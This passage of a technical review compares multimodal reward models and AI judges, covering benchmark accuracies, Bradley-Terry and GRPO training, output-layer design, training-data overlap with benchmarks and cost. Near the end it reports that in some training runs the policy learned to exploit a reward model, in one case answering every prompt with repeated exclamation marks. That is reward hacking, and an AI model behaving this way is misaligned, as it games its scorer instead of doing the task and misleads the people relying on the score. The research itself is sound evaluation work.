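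The voting result also suggests that unreadable verdicts may explain R1-Reward's low score. A judge that picks the wrong answer most of the time should get worse with more votes, but R1-Reward gained 14.3 points. Suppose 39% of its verdicts are right, 30% are wrong and 31% are unreadable. If the evaluator ignores the unreadable ones, 57% of the rest are right, and voting over nine independent samples would give an accuracy of about 63%. The 30% and 31% are invented, but the example shows that unreadable verdicts could produce both the low single score and the large gain. Counting R1-Reward's unreadable outputs would test this.

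Flex-Judge, which learned to judge from text alone, did even worse, scoring 34.6% while the same base model scored 54.6%. Skywork-VL Reward transferred best among the 7-billion-parameter critics. As a scalar model, it always returns a usable score, so unreadable verdicts can't lower its accuracy.

LLaVA-Critic-72B's result is more encouraging for supervised training. It scored 52.0% with one frame per video, barely above chance, and 63.0% with 64 frames, so it uses the additional frames even though its critic training contained no videos. Qwen2.5-VL models without critic training gained less from more frames, and the larger one scored six points lower on safety with 64 frames than with two.

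### Joint training on several judging tasks

A critic may transfer poorly because it was trained on only one kind of judgment. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, trained a single judge, MT-RL-Judge, on six tasks at once. They started from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which is also MJ1's base model, and used GRPO with rewards for a correct verdict and the right format.

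Each task is a yes-or-no judgment on one image. Three are about the quality of generated images (naturalness, technical quality and whether the content makes sense), two are about whether an image matches a text, and one is about whether an image is unsafe.

The researchers measure performance by macro-F1. F1 combines precision, the share of a judge's "yes" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of true "yes" cases that it finds:

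F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

They use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", which penalises a judge that relies on the more common label. On one of the text-matching sets, 78% of the test images are positive, so always answering "yes" gives 78% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 44%.

The table averages the reported macro-F1 over the six tasks.

| Judge | Average macro-F1 |
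|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.3 |
| Supervised, one judge per task | 78.2 |
| Supervised, all tasks together | 79.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, one judge per task | 79.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, all tasks together (MT-RL-Judge) | 79.7 |

Wu, Kan and colleagues describe MT-RL-Judge as the best judge overall, but the scores in the last three rows are practically equal, and MT-RL-Judge has the top score on only two of the six tasks. On unsafe images it scored 85.2, five points below a supervised specialist. Joint training improved the supervised judges by 1.7 points on average but did not improve those trained by reinforcement learning. A company would still save money by running one judge instead of six.

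The judges differed much more on MJ-Bench, a dataset that none of them had trained on. For each example, the judge sees two images and picks the one that matches a text better or the one that is safer.

| Judge | Matching a text (macro-F1) | Safety (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| Supervised, all tasks together | 55.8 | 49.4 |
| MT-RL-Judge | 60.6 | 82.2 |

Supervised training made the judge worse than its base model on both tasks, by almost 24 points on safety. MT-RL-Judge gained nine points on safety and about one on matching. The supervised judge was trained only to answer "yes" or "no" about a single image, and it seems to have partly lost the ability to do anything else.

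The training had covered both text matching and safety, so only the format of these tasks is new. The result is good evidence that MT-RL-Judge can move from pointwise judgments to comparisons, but little evidence about whether it could judge kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on. The evaluation also lacks a judge trained by reinforcement learning on a single task, so the gain on safety could come entirely from reinforcement learning, or from reasoning before the verdict, rather than from the variety of tasks.

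The two transfer experiments changed different things, which may explain why their results on reinforcement learning seem to conflict. R1-Reward kept its pairwise format and received far longer visual input, whereas MT-RL-Judge received one more image and a new question. In both experiments, the judge that failed dropped to chance or below on material that its base model could handle. A developer who wants to use a critic on a new kind of input should therefore first compare it with its base model on the same pairs, and count how many of the critic's outputs contain a verdict.

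## BaseReward: scalar scores without a written critique

A generative critic takes time to write out its reasons and sometimes finishes without giving a verdict. A scalar reward model avoids both problems because it returns only a number for each answer, but leaving out the critique may reduce accuracy.

### Bradley-Terry training

The loss described earlier for scalar reward models comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability. If the chosen answer scores r_w and the rejected one r_l, then

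P(chosen answer wins) = σ(r_w − r_l).

Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale, with one point of reward equal to about 174 rating points. The loss, −log σ(r_w − r_l), is the negative logarithm of P.

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.3. The difference is 1.2, the predicted probability is 0.77, and the loss is 0.26. The next update pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − 0.77 = 0.23. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.46 and the push 0.77. Once the chosen answer leads by five points, the push is below 0.01, so the model learns mainly from pairs it gets wrong or only narrowly gets right.

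This makes wrong labels harmful. If the model firmly prefers the better answer but the label names the other one, training pushes the model toward the worse answer with close to maximum strength. GRPO, by contrast, gives no training signal from such a pair when all the sampled verdicts disagree with the label.

### Judges trained on the same data

*BaseReward* compares several types of judge trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the roughly 200,000 pairs used for R1-Reward. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over each benchmark's categories. The last column excludes the safety questions because, in the public release, they all have the same correct response.

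| Output of the judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Without safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 75.6 | 64.5 | 68.1 |
| Critique, then a score | 62.8 | 63.9 | 61.4 |
| Verdict only, "1" or "2" | 73.1 | 69.3 | 68.3 |
| Reasons, then a verdict | 64.1 | 72.5 | 68.6 |
| The same after reinforcement learning (R1-Reward) | 71.4 | 82.2 | 79.3 |

With safety excluded, three of the four supervised judges score about the same on Multimodal RewardBench. Training a judge to write reasons, rather than only a verdict, barely improved its score there and lowered its VL-RewardBench score by nine points. The reasons seem to help only after reinforcement learning, which added almost 11 points. But the comparison doesn't include a judge trained with reinforcement learning to give only verdicts, so the gain may not depend on the reasons.

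The scalar model's lead on VL-RewardBench is less secure than it looks. In R1-Reward's ablation, another scalar model trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on this data averaged only 53.8%, almost 22 points lower. Both models output scalars, so the details of training must matter a great deal.

### The output layer and the base model

One such detail is the layer that produces the score. The model averaged 70.3% on VL-RewardBench with a single linear layer, the usual choice, and 75.6% with two layers separated by a SiLU activation, which replaces each value z with z · σ(z). With the single layer, the scalar model would have ranked below both R1-Reward and the judge that outputs only a verdict.

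Some of this difference is probably chance. The researchers also tried two layers with no activation function, which can represent no more than a single layer can, because two linear steps combine into one. This version still scored 2.9 points (five pairs) higher than the single layer on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. Three, four and five layers with SiLU averaged 70.8%, 68.6% and 72.7% on VL-RewardBench, which shows no clear trend. The researchers also chose the design using benchmarks that they later used for the final results.

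Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, tested the same choice on Molmo2-4B, an open VLM with 4 billion parameters. They present their result as confirming *BaseReward*'s, but SiLU's advantage over a linear layer on VL-RewardBench was only 0.1 points, compared with 5.3 in *BaseReward*. Its average advantage over six benchmarks was 0.8 points.

*BaseReward* also tested two common additions to training, and neither helped. One penalises scores far from zero. The other divides each score by the logarithm of the answer's length to counter a preference for long answers, but this favours longer answers when scores are negative. A score of −4 becomes −1.02 for a 50-token answer and −0.64 for a 500-token answer, so the longer answer ranks higher.

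The choice of base model made a larger difference. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, a scalar model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 93.5%, and one built on InternVL3-8B scored 83.7%. Model size mattered most on VL-RewardBench, where the 3B, 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-VL scored 71.1%, 79.8% and 82.8%. On Multimodal RewardBench, the same three models scored 66.2%, 67.1% and 70.5%.

### Training on text alone

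The researchers trained a separate reward model on each of 11 datasets. The four below show what happens when the preference pairs contain no images. All figures are percentages, and the last column is a text-only test.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V, with images | 83,000 | 73.2 | 72.4 | 65.3 | 71.4 |
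| MMPR, with images | 2 million | 78.7 | 64.1 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| Ultra-Hard, text only | 63,000 | 56.1 | 82.3 | 68.4 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-2, text only | 378,000 | 59.8 | 80.0 | 71.4 | 81.6 |

Surprisingly, the models trained on text do as well as the others on Multimodal RewardBench and much better on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. They can still use the image during testing because the base model can already interpret images. Preference training may mainly teach general standards for good answers, such as correctness and relevance, which a model can learn from text.

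VL-RewardBench is the exception. The model trained on RLAIF-V scored 92.4% on the benchmark's hallucination category, which takes some of its pairs from RLAIF-V. The two text-trained models scored around 60% on that category.

The researchers attribute part of the benefit of text-only data to its safety examples. This explanation is incomplete, since the model trained on MMPR scored 97.7% on safety without any text-only pairs. They also conclude that adding text to multimodal data improves a multimodal judge, but they trained on one dataset at a time, which doesn't test this. A direct test would compare training on the same multimodal pairs with and without the text.

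A model trained on both multimodal and text pairs, however, did no better on text benchmarks than one trained on text pairs alone, and an ordinary language model of similar size beat both. The researchers therefore recommend using a separate reward model for prompts without images.

### BaseReward's results and its sources

The final model, BaseReward, is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the two-layer output, trained on 2.8 million pairs from seven datasets. About 70% of the pairs come from MMPR, and about 20% are text-only. The table shows results, in percent, for BaseReward and other judges with about 7 billion parameters.

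| Judge | Output | VL-RewardBench, overall | VL-RewardBench, macro average | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaseReward | Score | 82.2 | 80.9 | 72.8 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | Score | 73.1 | 69.0 | 74.2 |
| R1-Reward | Reasons and verdict | 71.9 | 71.4 | 82.2 |
| MR. Judge-7B | Reasons and verdict | 75.5 | 71.1 | Not reported |
| MM-RLHF-Reward-7B | Critique and score | 50.2 | 51.0 | 67.1 |

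The macro average is the safer comparison because the overall accuracies don't match the category scores. Weighted by the number of pairs, BaseReward's category scores give an overall accuracy of about 86%, not 82.2%, and R1-Reward's overall figure has a similar problem. The category scores are also uncertain, because one table in *BaseReward* lists R1-Reward's 63.8% under reasoning and another lists it under general questions. The columns are reversed in at least one of the tables, but this doesn't affect the macro average.

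By that measure, BaseReward leads R1-Reward by 9.4 points. On Multimodal RewardBench, however, R1-Reward leads by the same margin and is ahead in all seven categories. The researchers attribute BaseReward's deficit mainly to a lack of coding and related preference data. BaseReward's 50.3% on coding is no better than guessing, but R1-Reward's average lead is still 7.5 points without coding.

The training sources help explain why the order changes. BaseReward's training data includes all of RLAIF-V and all the pairs used to train R1-Reward, some of which come from the same sources as VL-RewardBench and MM-RLHF-RewardBench. *BaseReward* doesn't report removing test items from this data. Li, Fan and colleagues found that training on RLAIF-V raised accuracy by 16 to 20 points on the quarter of VL-RewardBench that overlaps with it. An effect of that size would add four to five points to overall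 accuracy. R1-Reward may have benefited too, so overlap probably explains only part of BaseReward's lead over it. The overlap is a bigger problem for the comparison between BaseReward and prompted judges.

### Skywork-VL Reward

Skywork-VL Reward is another scalar model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its final training set has about 190,000 pairs, 70% of them with images. The pairs come from LLaVA-Critic's dataset, RLAIF-V, a set of text preferences, and about 50,000 comparisons of solutions to science and mathematics problems, which the company's annotators labelled.

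*Skywork-VL Reward* first trained a temporary reward model on the public data and used it to find doubtful pairs. If the chosen answer scored low or barely beat the rejected one, GPT-4o wrote a new chosen answer. The new answers make the pairs clearer, but they could also teach the final model to recognise GPT-4o's style. The temporary model's mistakes also affect which answers are replaced.

The finished model scored 73.1% overall on VL-RewardBench, 25 points above its untrained base (48.0%). The gain came almost entirely from hallucination (42.0% to 80.0%) and general questions (43.4% to 66.0%). Reasoning fell from 63.0% to 61.0%, which is disappointing after training on so many scientific comparisons. The researchers removed duplicates within their training data but don't report checking for overlap with the benchmark, so the model's result is open to the same doubt as BaseReward's.

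BaseReward was also used to select preference data for training a VLM that writes out its reasoning. The VLM's score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, rose from 69.2% to 73.5%. Data selected by InternVL3-8B, which had not been trained as a reward model, produced more than half of that gain, raising the score to 71.8%.

### A critique followed by a score

MM-RLHF-Reward-7B, the semi-scalar model introduced earlier, writes a critique of each answer before scoring the answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained its scoring layer with the Bradley-Terry loss, as they would a scalar model, but each score r(x, y, c) also depends on the critique c.

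The evidence that critiques help is mixed. In their own test, Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that writing critiques raised accuracy from 75% to 85% compared with a scoring layer alone. In *BaseReward*, the critique model scored almost 13 points lower than the scalar model on VL-RewardBench. Its critiques came from GPT-4o, whereas Zhang, Yu and colleagues started from human comments and tested on data from the same dataset. The critique model is also slower because it writes two critiques per pair.

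Because critiques vary between runs, repeated sampling can help. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues sampled up to seven critiques per answer on VideoRewardBench and added up the scores, which is equivalent to averaging them. This raised accuracy from 54.5% to 56.5%. Majority voting over the same kind of runs did not improve accuracy.

An invented example shows how the two methods can disagree.

| Run | Score of answer 1 | Score of answer 2 | Winner |
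|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | Answer 1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Answer 2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Answer 2 |
| Sum | 4.1 | 2.8 | Answer 1 |

Voting picks answer 2 because it wins twice, both times very narrowly. Adding the scores accounts for the size of each win. Still, a gain of two points is only about 31 of the benchmark's 1,563 pairs, and it requires 14 critiques per pair instead of two.

### Scoring several answers in one pass

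An ordinary scalar model processes the image again for every answer it scores. In April 2026, Yang and colleagues described a model that avoids this by placing the prompt and all the answers in one sequence, with a special separator between answers. After a single pass, a small output layer computes each answer's score from the model's internal state at the end of that answer.

For N answers with scores r₁ to r_N, the training loss is

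loss = −log( e^(r_best) / Σ e^(r_i) ).

If the best of four answers scores 2.0 and the others 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5, the model gives the best one a probability of 0.60 and the loss is 0.51. With two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss.

The model reads from left to right, so the last answer's score can depend on all the earlier answers, while the first answer's score depends on none of the others. Yang and colleagues shuffled the order of answers in training to discourage position bias, but shuffling does not remove this asymmetry.

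They compared joint scoring with separate scoring on two base models, using the same 73,000 training samples. MR²Bench-Image and MR²Bench-Video are their own tests, in which the judge must pick the best of four answers. Each cell shows the percent accuracy of separate scoring, then joint scoring.

| Test | Molmo2-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 57.7 → 62.1 | 67.4 → 63.6 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 61.9 → 73.8 | 73.5 → 71.2 |
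| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 64.7 → 88.8 | 88.8 → 84.7 |
| MR²Bench-Image | 41.2 → 52.5 | 49.6 → 58.8 |
| VideoRewardBench | 60.8 → 64.3 | 58.1 → 64.9 |
| MR²Bench-Video | 37.6 → 47.1 | 40.6 → 47.5 |

Joint scoring did better than separate scoring with both base models for choosing among four answers and for judging videos. For pairs of answers about images, it helped Molmo2 but made Qwen3-VL two to four points worse. The separate-scoring version of Molmo2 may have trained badly, since its 64.7% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench looks unusually low for a trained scalar model.

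The gain in speed is more consistent. With two answers, joint scoring was about 1.9 times as fast as separate scoring. With four, it was 3.9 times as fast on videos and twice as fast on images. The gain is larger on videos because the answers share more of the input. If a video takes 12,000 tokens and each of four answers takes 100, separate scoring processes 48,400 tokens and joint scoring processes 12,400. If an image takes 1,500 tokens and each answer takes 400, the totals are 7,600 and 3,100.

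Yang and colleagues' final Molmo2 model, trained on 436,000 samples, scored 82.2% on VL-RewardBench, 20 points more than the version trained on 73,000. On Multimodal RewardBench, its score was 73.2%, compared with 73.8% for the earlier version. More than a third of the full training set comes from RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, POVID and WildVision, which are all sources of VL-RewardBench, and the paper doesn't mention removing test pairs. These shared sources could explain why the score improved only on VL-RewardBench.

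### Cost as a judge and as a reward

*BaseReward* describes its model as very fast but gives no timings. For a single pair of answers, a scalar model doesn't necessarily do less computation than a generative judge. Suppose the image and question take 2,000 tokens, each answer 150 and the written reasons 400. A scalar model that scores each answer separately processes 4,300 tokens, while a generative judge that sees both answers together processes 2,700. The scalar model is still likely to be faster, because it can process its input in parallel, whereas the generative judge has to write its 400 tokens one after another.

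The number of answers matters more. In reinforcement learning with eight answers per prompt, a scalar model needs eight passes. When *BaseReward* used R1-Reward for this, it compared all 56 ordered pairs. With the same invented lengths, the pairwise comparisons take about 151,000 tokens, 22,400 of them written by the judge, while the scalar model takes 17,200.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with each model as the source of rewards. Their table shows BaseReward ahead on seven of nine scores and slightly behind on two, although they write that it was better on every benchmark. The average difference was 0.8 points. This is weak evidence that BaseReward gives better rewards, but it suggests that a developer can skip the written comparisons without losing much.

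BaseReward alone lowered the MathVista score from 61.8% to 60.9%, while checking against the known answer raised it to 63.1%. Combining the two worked best, reaching 64.3% on MathVista and the highest or joint-highest result on eight of the nine scores. The combined rule gives a correct answer 1 and any other answer σ(score), the sigmoid of its BaseReward score. A wrong answer that BaseReward rates highly can therefore earn almost as much as a correct one, since a score of 4 earns 0.98.

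Yang and colleagues had more trouble with separate scores as rewards. In two of their four training runs, the model being trained learned to exploit the reward model, and in one it answered every prompt with repeated exclamation marks. The run with joint scoring remained stable. But the separate-scoring judge was also much less accurate, so the instability may come from its mistakes rather than from scoring answers separately.

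Scalar scores also seem easier for different teams to reproduce. The table gives macro averages on VideoRewardBench from two evaluations, in percent.

| Judge | Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL Reward | 60.4 | 62.9 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 54.4 | 57.1 |
| R1-Reward | 38.4 | 61.2 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 56.9 | 14.7 |

The two scalar models' scores differ by less than three points between the evaluations, while the generative critics' scores differ by 23 and 42 points. LLaVA-Critic's 14.7% includes a score of 1.4% on safety, which is hard to explain except by missing or unreadable verdicts. The same problem probably lowered R1-Reward's score in the first evaluation.

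### What a single number leaves out

A scalar score comes with no reasons for a reader to check. In one published example, Skywork-VL Reward scored two solutions to a geometry problem 5.86 and −15.5, although both reached the right answer. *Skywork-VL Reward* attributes the low score to the solution's repeated use of the word "wait", but that is the researchers' explanation, and the model may have reacted to the length or to something else. A generative judge's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its verdict either, but a reader can compare them with the image and find false statements.

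A developer also can't easily change what the score measures. Prometheus-Vision accepts a new rubric in each prompt, but a scalar model learns its criteria from preference pairs. Adding a rubric to its prompt may have little effect unless its training included rubrics. Changing the criteria properly requires new pairs and more training.

Repeated sampling, which improved R1-Reward, can't help a model that always gives the same answer the same score. The closest alternative is to average the scores of several models. *BaseReward* added a second model built on Qwen2-VL-7B, which raised the macro average from 80.9% to 82.9% and the Multimodal RewardBench score from 72.8% to 73.6%. The developer has to train and run that second model, and the two sets of scores need a similar scale. If one model scores an answer 0.5 points above its rival and the other scores it 5 points below, the average will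 favor the rival, even if the second model's scores are always that far apart.
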